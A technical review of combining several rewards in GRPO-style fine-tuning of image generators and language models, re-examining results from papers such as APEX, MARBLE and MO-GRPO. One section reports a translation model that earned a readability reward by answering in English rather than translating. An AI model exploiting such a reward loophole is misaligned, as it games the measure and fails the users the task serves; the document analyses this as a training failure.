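In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, OCR accuracy and GenEval together. They argue that most generated images are "specialist samples", which carry useful information about only some of these rewards. A picture of a cat, for example, doesn't help teach a model to render text, and a sign with perfect lettering may look quite ordinary. Adding the rewards together dilutes this information.

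The cat example is less troublesome because when a prompt asks for no text, the OCR reward normally has no spread within the group and doesn't affect the result. Dilution occurs when all the rewards vary for unrelated reasons. Suppose five equally weighted rewards have equal spreads, no correlation and bell-shaped scores, and one image's lettering is two standard deviations above the group's mean. If OCR accuracy were the only reward, the image's advantage would be 2. In the sum, the lettering contributes $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, and the other four rewards add a random amount with a standard deviation that is also 0.89. The advantage is therefore negative in about 16% of cases, and training then discourages the image despite its excellent lettering.

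These errors average out over many images, so dilution slows learning without biasing it. In this example, the model needs roughly five times as many images to estimate the lettering gradient as precisely as it would with one reward, though the same images also help it learn from the other four rewards. The calculation already assumes equal spreads, so equalising them would not remove the dilution.

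Zhao and colleagues also plot the standardised rewards of individual images, and few images are above average on every reward. On its own, this is weak evidence that images specialise, because with five unrelated rewards only about one image in 32 would be above average on all of them by chance.

Their main evidence comes from measuring gradients. For each mini-batch of images, they computed a gradient for each of the five rewards and averaged these to get the weighted-sum update. They then took the cosine of the angle between this update and each gradient. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the update works against that reward on those images. The lowest of the five cosines was negative in 80% of mini-batches and averaged −0.13. The average over all five rewards was 0.46, so the update still helped most of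 them.

The 80% figure comes from four of five mini-batches. If the batches were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 28% to 99%. The measurement shows that such opposition occurs but gives little idea of how often.

The "weighted sum" that Zhao and colleagues measured is a sum of normalised rewards, not raw ones. They standardised each reward separately for each prompt before computing its gradient. They prove that, in the training method they use, averaging these gradients gives the same update as averaging the standardised rewards, provided no advantage reaches a preset limit, and none did in their runs. They still found opposition between the update and some reward after making the spreads equal, so the variance effect cannot explain it.

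The result also does little to confirm the specialist-sample explanation. Zhao and colleagues did not compare batches with many such images to batches with few. Unrelated scores weaken a reward's gradient, but on average they don't reverse it. For the cosine to be negative, the other gradients must oppose the reward's gradient strongly enough to outweigh its own contribution. If all five gradients were equally long, that reward's cosines with the other four would have to add up to less than −1. Such gradient conflict could arise even if every image were informative about every reward. It was avoidable, however, since the update direction that *MARBLE*'s algorithm chose had a positive cosine with all five gradients in all five batches.

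### When improving one reward lowers another

All the rewards act on the same parameters, so a step taken for one of them usually changes the others too. Write $g_k = \nabla J_k$ for the gradient of reward $k$'s average, and suppose the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the weighted sum of the gradients. *APEX* gives the resulting change in reward $k$, to first order:

$$\Delta J_k \approx \eta\Big(w_k \|g_k\|^2 + \sum_{l \neq k} w_l \|g_k\|\,\|g_l\| \cos\phi_{kl}\Big)$$

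The first term is the gain from reward $k$'s own share of the step, and it is never negative. Each remaining term is the side effect of another reward $l$, where $\phi_{kl}$ is the angle between the two gradients. Improving $l$ also helps $k$ when the cosine of this angle is positive, and has no effect on $k$ when it is zero. When the cosine is negative, improving $l$ harms $k$ in proportion to the length of $l$'s gradient.

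Suppose OCR accuracy has a gradient of length 2, an aesthetic score has a gradient of length 0.5, and the cosine between them is −0.5. If each reward has a weight of one half, the aesthetic score gains $0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$ per unit of step size from its own gradient and loses $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ from the OCR gradient. It therefore falls by 0.125, even though the two weights are equal, while OCR accuracy rises by $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$. If both gradients had length 1 at the same angle, both rewards would rise by 0.25.

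With two rewards, reward $k$ falls when

$$\cos\phi_{kl} < -\frac{w_k\|g_k\|}{w_l\|g_l\|}$$

In the example, the threshold is −0.25. If the weighted gradients were equally long, the threshold would be −1 and neither reward could fall. With three or more rewards, one can fall even when the weighted gradients are equally long, because several gradients that each moderately oppose its gradient can together outweigh it.

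The variance effect can therefore make a conflict worse. A reward with a wide spread can have a long gradient, which lowers the other reward even when the two disagree only mildly. But multiplying a reward by a positive constant only changes the length of its gradient, so no choice of units can turn a negative cosine between gradients into a positive one. Equal spreads don't guarantee equal gradient lengths either. Standardising each reward separately does slightly more than change its units, because it divides by a different number for each prompt. This changes the relative weight of the prompts and can change a gradient's direction, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce the conflict.

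*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues against *GDPO* that conflicting rewards still compete within a single update, however carefully the program scales them. Liu and colleagues' maths experiments fit that argument, since correctness dipped early in training while the length reward rose, whichever order of normalisation they used.

The first-order formula describes a small step along the plain gradient. Adam and GRPO's clipping change that step, so a reward may move in the opposite direction from the one the formula predicts.

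### Do conflicts come in bursts?

In the training runs of *APEX*, which used OCR accuracy, PickScore, DeQA and the aesthetic score as rewards, the gradients were compatible much of the time but occasionally opposed each other strongly. If conflicts follow this pattern, an average over the whole run would understate how severe the worst ones are.

This observation relies on gradients that *APEX* estimates from a single micro-batch of eight images, although each training epoch produced 1,152 (48 prompts with 24 images each). In a sample of eight, two unrelated scores have a correlation below −0.5 about one time in ten. Four rewards form six pairs, so even if the rewards were unrelated, roughly half of such samples would contain at least one pair that looks strongly opposed. Gradients computed from those images would tend to look opposed as well.

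*APEX* smooths the estimates by giving 80% of the weight to the previous value and 20% to the new one. This reduces the noise but makes it last longer, so half the influence of an unusual micro-batch remains three epochs later. Brief episodes of apparent conflict should therefore appear even if the true angles between the gradients never change. Repeating the estimate on several micro-batches from the same epoch would separate real bursts of conflict from sampling noise.

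### Does a falling variance show growing conflict?

*APEX* reports a second sign of conflict between rewards. Its program standardises each reward separately, adds the results with their weights to get a combined advantage, and then standardises that too. Before this last step, the variance of the combined advantage fell from about 0.40 early in training to about 0.28 later. *APEX* attributes the fall to covariances between the rewards becoming negative as the model nears the Pareto front and gains on one reward start to come at the expense of another.

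The arithmetic doesn't bear this out. When every reward has a variance of 1, the variance of the weighted sum is

$$\sum_k w_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\, \rho_{kl}$$

where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$. With four equal weights this simplifies to $0.25 + 0.75\,\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation over the six pairs. A variance of 0.40 then corresponds to an average correlation of 0.20, and 0.28 to one of 0.04. The rewards went from mildly correlated to almost uncorrelated. Negative correlations on average would have pushed the variance below 0.25.

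The weights in *APEX* change during training, and unequal weights raise the value expected from uncorrelated rewards. Weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would raise it to exactly 0.28. Only more uneven weights would require the covariances to be negative overall, and *APEX* describes its weights as relatively stable. Some pairs of rewards could still have become negatively correlated while others stayed positively correlated, but a single total can't show this.

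Part of the fall may have nothing to do with correlation. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a separately standardised reward has a variance close to 1 within a group, unless the reward is constant there, in which case all its standardised values are zero. OCR accuracy becomes constant on any prompt where all 24 images have perfect lettering. Suppose the average correlation stays at 0.20 for every pair of rewards. The combined variance is then 0.40 in a group where all four rewards vary, but 0.26 in a group where OCR accuracy is constant. If OCR accuracy were constant on no prompts at the start and on half of them by the end, the average combined variance would drop from 0.40 to 0.33, which is more than half of the observed fall.

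Even a real decline in correlation would be weak evidence of gradient conflict, because correlation describes how scores vary across images, while conflict depends on how they change with the parameters. Early in training, some images are probably poor in every respect and score badly on all four rewards, which makes the rewards correlate. Once the model stops producing such images, the remaining differences are closer to independent. This would fit a milder version of the *APEX* account, in which the model has already made the easy improvements that raise every reward at once.

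The practical effect is modest. A drop in variance from 0.40 to 0.28 shrinks the typical advantage by 16%. *APEX* compares this to an unintended cut in the learning rate and reverses it with its second standardisation. But *APEX* also uses Adam, which already offsets much of any uniform shrinkage in the gradient.

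## Which rewards win and which lose in text-to-image training?

In several experiments, image generators trained on a fixed sum of rewards improved a lot on one reward and little on another. The aesthetic score lagged in *APEX*, and PickScore lagged in the main experiment of Zhao and colleagues. *POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse of the *APEX* pattern, with text accuracy lagging behind a score for visual appeal. Rule-based rewards therefore don't always improve more than perceptual ones.

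### Four rewards with equal weights

*APEX* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on four rewards (OCR accuracy, PickScore, DeQA and the aesthetic score), using groups of 24 images and 1,200 training steps. It trained only a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of added parameters. Each of the 20,000 training prompts is a request for a sign with a given text of 2 to 20 characters. The baseline gives each reward a fixed weight of one quarter, while the adaptive method standardises each reward separately and adjusts the weights during training. Two models, each trained on a single reward, serve as reference points.

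The OCR figures below come from 1,000 held-out sign prompts. According to *APEX*, the other three scores come from DrawBench, the general prompt set.

| Model | OCR accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic score | Hypervolume (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – |
| OCR only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.00 |
| PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.11 |
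| Four rewards, fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 |
| Four rewards, adaptive weights | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 |

Every reward rose under fixed weights, but unevenly. The rewards have different scales, so each gain is given here as a percentage of the largest gain that any model in the table made on the same reward. The fixed sum achieved 88% of the largest gain in OCR accuracy (0.29 out of 0.33), 50% in PickScore, 49% in DeQA and only 23% in the aesthetic score. The adaptive method achieved 73% in OCR accuracy, 72% in PickScore and 100% in the other two.

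The three lagging rewards still had some influence. The fixed-weight model scores 0.04 lower than the OCR-only model on OCR accuracy, but 0.18 higher on both PickScore and DeQA and 0.19 higher on aesthetic score.

The PickScore-only model was not trained on the aesthetic score, yet it reaches 5.92, the same as the adaptive method. Training on PickScore can evidently make a generator's images more attractive. The fixed sum's poor aesthetic result may therefore come partly from PickScore having too little influence, and the adaptive method's good result doesn't prove that the aesthetic reward itself gained much influence.

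### A doubtful baseline for PickScore

The untuned model's PickScore in this table, 21.72, is probably wrong, because it comes from a different set of prompts. Its score on DrawBench is 22.34, which Zhao and colleagues also list. If the tuned models' scores come from DrawBench, 22.34 is the right baseline for them.

The correction would shrink the adaptive method's gain in PickScore from 1.31, the figure in the abstract of *APEX*, to 0.69. The fixed sum's gain would shrink from 0.90 to 0.28, or from 50% to 24% of the largest gain. PickScore would then lag about as badly as the aesthetic score, and the imbalance would look worse.

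### Recomputing the hypervolumes

With the untuned scores from the table as the reference, the hypervolumes of the two four-reward models are the products of their rescaled gains:

$$\text{fixed:}\quad 0.29 \times \frac{0.90}{26} \times \frac{0.17}{5} \times \frac{0.12}{10} \approx 0.41 \times 10^{-5}$$

$$\text{adaptive:}\quad 0.24 \times \frac{1.31}{26} \times \frac{0.35}{5} \times \frac{0.53}{10} \approx 4.49 \times 10^{-5}$$

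Both match the published values. The adaptive result is about 10.9 times as large. This ratio is the product of four ratios, one for each reward: 0.83 for OCR accuracy, 1.46 for PickScore, 2.06 for DeQA and 4.42 for the aesthetic score. Their geometric mean is 1.8, so on a typical reward the adaptive method gained a little less than twice as much.

One small gain makes a product of gains much smaller. The fixed sum improved the aesthetic score by only 0.12, which alone accounts for a factor of 4.4 in the overall ratio. That ratio would have been 6 if the fixed sum's aesthetic score had been 0.1 higher, at 5.61, and 66 if it had been 0.1 lower. The OCR-only model has the best lettering but scores zero because its DeQA fell by 0.01 and its aesthetic score by 0.07. By the same measure, training on PickScore alone beats the fixed sum of four rewards by a factor of 2.7.

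Using the doubtful baseline of 22.34 shrinks both models' PickScore gains but raises the ratio between them to about 19, because the smaller gain shrinks proportionally more.

*APEX* also reports a ratio of 3.2, which it calculates by measuring the volume that ten checkpoints from each run cover together, with scores from early in training as the reference point. These early scores are lower than the table's untuned scores on all four rewards, so every gain is larger and the small differences between the methods matter less. Using the early scores as the reference point while keeping the table's final scores cuts the ratio from 10.9 to 2.3.

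OCR accuracy is 0.83 with adaptive weights and 0.88 with fixed ones, so the adaptive model does not Pareto-dominate the fixed-weight model, although *APEX* describes its result as Pareto dominance. None of the four tuned models dominates any other. A developer who cares mostly about legible signs would have reason to choose the fixed-weight model.

In some of the sample pictures in *APEX*, the fixed-weight model misspells words that the adaptive model spells correctly, although the fixed-weight model has the higher average accuracy. The samples are evidently not representative of how well the two models spell.

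### Did variance cause the imbalance?

*APEX* attributes the weak perceptual gains to the large variance of OCR accuracy. But it reports only the variance of the combined advantage under its own method, not the variance of any individual reward. The explanation is an inference from the outcome, since OCR accuracy rose most, as we would expect of a reward with large variance.

The paper reports that OCR accuracy had consistently large gradients in the adaptive run. But a gradient can be large because scores vary widely or because the model can easily learn to change them. Spelling may be easier to improve than beauty for a generator that already draws most letters correctly.

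The training prompts also favour OCR accuracy. They all ask for text, so the OCR reward applies in every group. OCR accuracy is also tested on held-out prompts that follow the training template, while the other rewards are tested on DrawBench, which covers many other subjects. A gain in beauty on pictures of signs might not carry over to DrawBench. Both methods used the same prompts, so these features can't explain the gap between them, but they may well make a fixed sum look worse for perceptual rewards than it generally is.

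Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If the baseline divides PickScore by 26, DeQA by 5 and the aesthetic score by 10 before adding them to OCR accuracy, the raw scores have weights of 1/26, 1/5 and 1/10, compared with 1 for OCR accuracy. An aesthetic spread of 0.2 points within a group would become 0.02, the value in the earlier worked example, where OCR accuracy had 15 times as much influence. *APEX* notes that the division has no effect on training because its method standardises each reward, which is true of the adaptive method but not of a baseline that sums the rewards before normalising. The adaptive method's upper limits for each reward are on the divided scale, which suggests that the program divides the scores during training too.

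So the baseline uses one untuned set of weights. Each method was also trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. A difference as large as 5.51 against 5.92 in aesthetic score is probably not due to the random seed, but a difference of 0.05 in OCR accuracy might be. The experiment is good evidence that this baseline neglected the perceptual rewards, but much weaker evidence about why.

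### Five rewards, and a different loser

On the same generator, Zhao and colleagues compared their method, MARBLE, with a fixed weighted sum of five rewards. The first five columns of the table below show these rewards. They also evaluated the trained models on three scores not used as training rewards: the aesthetic score and two learned models of human preference, ImageReward and UniReward. The single-reward models come from Flow-GRPO. The models in the last three rows were trained with another method, DiffusionNFT, which applies the advantages to the denoising loss instead of computing the probability of each step.

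| Model | OCR | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no guidance | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.204 | 20.51 | 0.237 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
| Untuned, with guidance | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.279 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| GenEval only | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.274 | 22.51 | 0.293 | 5.32 | 1.06 | 3.18 |
| OCR only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.280 | 22.41 | 0.290 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
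| PickScore only | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.316 | 23.50 | 0.280 | 5.90 | 1.29 | 3.37 |
| Rewards in stages | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.331 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| All five at once, fixed sum | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.300 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 6.15 | 1.16 | 3.04 |
| All five at once, MARBLE | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.355 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 6.59 | 1.53 | 3.52 |

The model trained on the fixed sum did well on both rule-based rewards, scoring 0.92 on GenEval and 0.91 on OCR accuracy. But its PickScore was 21.53, which is 0.81 below that of the untuned model with guidance. Its CLIPScore was also lower than the untuned model's, even though the sum included both PickScore and CLIPScore.

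Zhao and colleagues describe the result differently, writing that the fixed sum "performs substantially worse on the specialist objectives", meaning GenEval and OCR accuracy. But its larger loss is in PickScore. The fixed sum matches the staged model on OCR accuracy and trails it by only 0.02 on GenEval, but by 2.27 on PickScore. It trails MARBLE by 0.02 on GenEval, 0.05 on OCR accuracy and 1.30 on PickScore.

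PickScore either fell or rose too little, depending on whether the starting point is the model with or without guidance. With guidance, the program computes two predictions at each denoising step of image generation, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference. Models trained with DiffusionNFT normally don't need guidance. If these runs started from the unguided model, PickScore rose by 1.02. The ranking of the rewards is much the same from either starting point. Measured from the unguided model, the fixed sum achieved 96% of the largest gain in the table on GenEval and 94% on OCR accuracy, but 64% on HPSv2, 54% on CLIPScore and 31% on PickScore.

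The aesthetic score behaved quite differently than in *APEX*. It reached 6.15 under the fixed sum, higher than under staged training, although it was not one of the training rewards. So a perceptual score can rise under a fixed sum that does not include it. Training on HPSv2 may have raised the aesthetic score, as training on PickScore seems to have done in the single-reward runs.

People were less impressed than that score suggests. Zhao and colleagues asked 20 participants to rate 30 images from each DiffusionNFT model on a scale from 1 to 5. For image quality, the fixed sum averaged 2.79, staged training 3.58 and MARBLE 4.41. For agreement with the prompt, they averaged 3.60, 4.26 and 4.63. The fixed sum came last on both, which supports the view that something went wrong. But the study didn't include the untuned model, so we can't tell whether training made the pictures worse.

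The ratings also cast doubt on PickScore as the measure of that damage. Across the rated images, perceived image quality had a correlation of 0.17 with PickScore, 0.36 with the aesthetic score, and 0.66 with HPSv2.1. With about 90 images, a correlation of 0.17 is hard to distinguish from zero.

Whether the variance account could explain the PickScore result depends on how PickScore is scaled before the rewards are added. Zhao and colleagues describe a baseline that adds the rewards first and computes a single advantage from the total. If raw PickScores had a spread of 0.5 within a group, that would equal the largest spread a pass-or-fail reward can have, so adding them unscaled should have put PickScore among the winners. Dividing them by 26 first would reduce the spread to 0.02, and PickScore should then have lagged, as it did. The paper doesn't report the spreads needed to check this explanation.

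Two tables in the paper give PickScores of 22.83 and 22.62 for the full MARBLE method with the same main settings. The gap of 0.21 may reflect a difference in the final stage of training as well as noise. Either way, the shortfall of the fixed sum is several times larger.

### When text accuracy lags

Fan and colleagues used AnyText, a generator that is built to render text and takes the shape and position of the letters as extra input. Their three rewards were OCR accuracy, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. The baseline used GRPO with equal weights, groups of 16 images and 300 training steps. The 20,000 prompts covered general objects, street scenes with text, and posters, unlike the prompts in *APEX*.

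Their own method has two parts. It updates the model only on the images with the best and worst trade-offs in each group, and it also orders the prompts from easy to hard. The results for English text are:

| Model | Fully correct lines of text | Edit-distance score | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned AnyText | 0.7041 | 0.8827 | 0.8827 | 0.2624 |
| Fixed sum | 0.7246 | 0.8935 | 0.8970 | 0.2708 |
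| Selected images only | 0.7378 | 0.8923 | 0.8996 | 0.2700 |
| Selected images and ordered prompts | 0.7651 | 0.8983 | 0.8985 | 0.2694 |

The fixed sum has the highest HPSv2.1 of the four models but the fewest fully correct lines of the tuned ones. Its gain over untuned AnyText is 120% of the full method's gain on HPSv2.1, 91% on CLIPScore and 34% on fully correct lines. In the Chinese results, the fixed sum again has the highest HPSv2.1 and the fewest fully correct lines of the tuned models. The abstract of *POCA* reports improvements on all metrics, which is true relative to AnyText but not to the fixed sum.

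The evidence that a fixed sum neglected the text reward is weaker than it appears from the figures for fully correct lines. The text reward used in training was the edit-distance score, which gives partial credit for partly correct text. On that score, the fixed sum is slightly ahead of the version that only selects images, 0.8935 to 0.8923. The full method scores higher than the fixed sum, but it orders prompts by how hard they are for OCR accuracy, which gives text special attention that it doesn't get under the fixed sum.

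The result still doesn't fit the variance account well. Fan and colleagues plotted the distributions of all three rewards over their training set and found that CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 stayed within narrow bands, while OCR accuracy varied far more. Under sum-then-normalise, OCR accuracy should have dominated. Perhaps it didn't because the baseline standardised each reward before adding them. The paper describes earlier GRPO methods, including the one whose settings it follows, as handling each reward separately and then combining the results, but it doesn't state the order for its own baseline. If the baseline did standardise first, the unequal spreads wouldn't have mattered, and the difference between the rewards needs another explanation, such as how easily AnyText can improve on each.

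Fan and colleagues blame contradictory signals and point to 50 conflicting cases among 100 training samples. If a conflict means that one of two rewards is above its group average and the other is below, unrelated rewards would conflict about half the time, so 50 cases is what chance would produce.

### Photorealism against sketch

No single picture can fully satisfy some combinations of rewards. Golan and colleagues trained their adjustable generator, built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to produce both photorealistic images and sketches. They compared a version that adds the rewards before standardising them, which they call early scalarisation, with one that computes a separate standardised advantage and loss for each reward and then adds the weighted losses. Both started from the same checkpoint and trained for 12 epochs with the same settings.

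With equal weights, only the version that standardised the rewards before summing them produced a real blend of the two styles. The version that summed them first collapsed towards photorealism, and it jumped from one style to the other as the weights changed.

This is the most direct test of the order of operations in the image experiments described here. Adding losses instead of advantages makes no difference of its own, because the training method clips advantages only at 5, and no standardised score in a group of $G$ outputs can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 4.8 for 24 images. The test therefore compares summing the rewards before normalising with summing them after. Only the early version also rescales the final total to a standard deviation of one, so its updates are larger when the two rewards oppose each other.

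A second experiment quantifies the collapse. Golan and colleagues trained five models on fixed weighted sums and compared them with their adjustable model, ParetoSlider. They scored the results on two measures not used in training, a photorealism rating from the vision-language model Qwen and a sketch score from CLIP.

| Weight on photorealism | Fixed-sum models: photorealism / sketch | ParetoSlider: photorealism / sketch |
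|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.19 |
| 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.20 |

A fixed-sum model trained with a weight of 0.75 on photorealism still draws sketches. By the effective-weight formula, the sketch reward has more influence than the photorealism reward in this case if its spread is more than three times as large. The result is also an inefficient trade-off, because ParetoSlider scores higher on both measures with a weight of only 0.25 on photorealism.

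Training collapses towards photorealism in the first experiment and towards sketches in the second. The sketch rewards were apparently different. Golan and colleagues describe an image classifier for their main comparisons, but a rating from 1 to 5 by Qwen for the experiment with the five fixed-sum models. Two scorers that measure the same attribute can easily have different spreads, which would be enough to change which style wins, but this explanation is a guess without the measured spreads.

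A fixed sum doesn't always lead to collapse either. In image editing, Golan and colleagues used one reward for following the instruction and another for preserving the original picture. Five separate fixed-sum models covered this trade-off practically as well as ParetoSlider, with a hypervolume of 0.167 against 0.169 and a standard error of about 0.02 on each.

### Where the experiments agree and differ

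| Experiment | Strongest under the fixed sum | Weakest | Order of standardisation in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX* | OCR accuracy | Aesthetic score | After summing |
| Zhao and colleagues | GenEval, OCR accuracy | PickScore | After summing |
| Fan and colleagues | HPSv2.1 | Fully correct text | Unclear |
| Golan and colleagues, adjustable model | Photorealism | Sketch | After summing |
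| Golan and colleagues, separate models | Sketch | Photorealism | After summing |
| Golan and colleagues, image editing | Neither | Neither | After summing |

In every experiment except the image-editing one, another way of combining the same rewards gave a more even result, so the lagging reward could be improved. The type of reward that lagged varied between experiments. The experiments also differed in starting model, prompts, training method and mix of rewards, and any of these could affect which reward lags.

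The closest comparison is between *APEX* and Zhao and colleagues, who both used OCR accuracy and PickScore with the same generator. OCR accuracy ended near 0.9 under both fixed sums. Compared with the guided model's 22.34, PickScore was 0.28 higher under one sum and 0.81 lower under the other. The aesthetic score was higher where it was not a training reward (6.15) than where it had a quarter of the weight (5.51).

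## Does the same imbalance appear in language models?

The same imbalance appears in machine translation. GRPO training on the sum of an accuracy reward and a readability reward, where the readability reward had the larger spread, improved readability but reduced accuracy. Training on maths problems with a length limit also gives unbalanced results, but mainly because the length reward is easier to earn than the correctness reward. It is still unclear whether unequal spreads matter in training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

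### A test with artificial rewards

Ichihara and colleagues started with a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Each of the 50 arms had a fixed quality, and three rewards measured that quality with random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, so that the two were negatively correlated. A small neural network picked arms in groups of eight for 5,000 steps, with five random seeds.

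GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them, improved all three and found good arms sooner.

The three rewards in this test did not conflict, because they rank the arms in the same order on average. A program that actually maximised the noisiest one would also do well on the others. The problem was noise, which gives the summed reward a standard deviation of about 9.1, while differences in quality give it one of only 2.9 if a group contains randomly chosen arms. Standardising each reward separately changes these to 0.72 for noise and 1.63 for quality, so the ratio of signal to noise rises from 0.3 to 2.3.

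### Readable translations

For a more realistic test, the same team trained models of about three billion parameters to translate English into Japanese or Chinese. The accuracy reward was BLEURT for both languages, and the readability reward was jReadability for Japanese and TRank for Chinese, with TRank's sign reversed so that easier text scored higher. GPT-4o-mini then compared each tuned model's translations with the untuned model's, considering both accuracy and readability. The table gives scores for the untuned model, GRPO and MO-GRPO, in that order.

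| Language and model | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the untuned model (GRPO / Dr. GRPO / MO-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.86 / 0.76 | 66.0% / 68.4% / 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.67 | 53.0% / 69.6% / 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.90 / 0.69 | 35.6% / 42.6% / 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 2.73 / 3.20 / 2.85 | 53.9% / 62.4% / 68.1% |
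| Chinese, Llama | 0.69 / 0.62 / 0.71 | 2.44 / 2.98 / 2.55 | 33.2% / 28.3% / 71.7% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all five cases. Standard deviations were measured for this experiment, unlike for the image experiments. On the Japanese test passages, the standard deviation of readability was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on the model and the kind of text. Readability also had a larger standard deviation than BLEURT throughout Sarashina's GRPO training.

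In an extreme case, the GRPO-trained Llama was asked for an easily readable Japanese translation of a sentence about technology and working from home, and it answered in simple English. The answer scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and it still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT, though it left out the statement that our lives have changed and garbled the part about working from home. In the Chinese task, 14.7% of the untuned Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% after GRPO and 70.7% after Dr. GRPO, and fell to 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

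### How much of the damage came from variance?

GRPO maximised the sum it was given, but adding the raw scores undervalued accuracy. The English answer has a total of 1.56 and the Japanese one 1.09, so the plain sum ranks the English answer higher, even though it isn't a translation. The GRPO model also has a higher total than the MO-GRPO model in all five rows of the table.

The model could also earn the readability reward without translating, and closing this loophole removed most of the harm. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, Llama's share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The two methods' win rates were then 71.5% and 74.0%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points instead of 38.5. The gap shrank even though the penalty must have widened the spread of the readability reward in any group that mixed languages.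 The reward's larger spread explains why training favoured readability, but the result was disastrous only because of the loophole.

The imbalance also varied with the model and the group size. Under GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's readability rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with no loss of accuracy, while Llama 3 8B gained 0.03 in readability and lost 0.02 in accuracy. Sarashina improved on both rewards with two outputs per group, but with six, its readability reached 0.87 and its accuracy fell to 0.64, below the untuned model's 0.66.

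Dr. GRPO did much less damage than GRPO in Japanese, although both give the two rewards the same relative influence. The penalty for moving away from the original model may explain this. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the summed reward within a group, and Dr. GRPO does not. If that standard deviation is 0.2, Dr. GRPO's advantages are five times smaller, so the penalty has five times as much relative weight. TRank scores often have a standard deviation above 1, in which case leaving out the division reduces the penalty's relative weight. This fits the Chinese results for Llama, where Dr. GRPO pushed readability further than GRPO (3.15 against 2.98), but not those for Qwen, where it pushed readability less.

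### Following instructions at a suitable length

In their last experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama to follow general instructions. One reward was the score from RM-Mistral-7B, a model of human preference that tends to favour long answers. The other was 1 when an answer's length was within 10% of a reference answer's length, and fell as the difference grew.

GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. Dr. GRPO moved both further, to 6.24 and 0.34. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting values. Llama showed the same pattern across the three methods. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the untuned model the right outcome when two rewards oppose each other. But it also means training achieved almost nothing, and the two rewards don't always conflict, since an answer can get better without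 getting longer. An unbounded preference score could easily vary more than a length reward capped at 1, but they don't report how much either reward varied on this task.

### Tool calling

GDPO also standardises each reward before adding them together. Liu and colleagues first tested it on tool calling, in which a model must choose an outside program and fill in its parameters. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and averaged the results over five runs.

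| Model and method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untuned | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untuned | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, so its spread can be up to six times that of the format reward, which is either 0 or 1. Under GRPO, the 1.5B model's format compliance still rose by more than 70 points, so variance doesn't decide everything. GDPO also did better than GRPO on correctness, even though equalising the spreads should reduce that reward's influence, so rebalancing alone can't explain GDPO's advantage.

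The 0% result fits the variance account better. Without the division, if four responses tie on correctness and only one has the right format, that response's advantage is just 0.75. If one response gets 3 for correctness and the rest get −3, its advantage is 4.5. Questions where correctness varies can therefore outweigh those where only format varies. This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues describe the failure only as instability.

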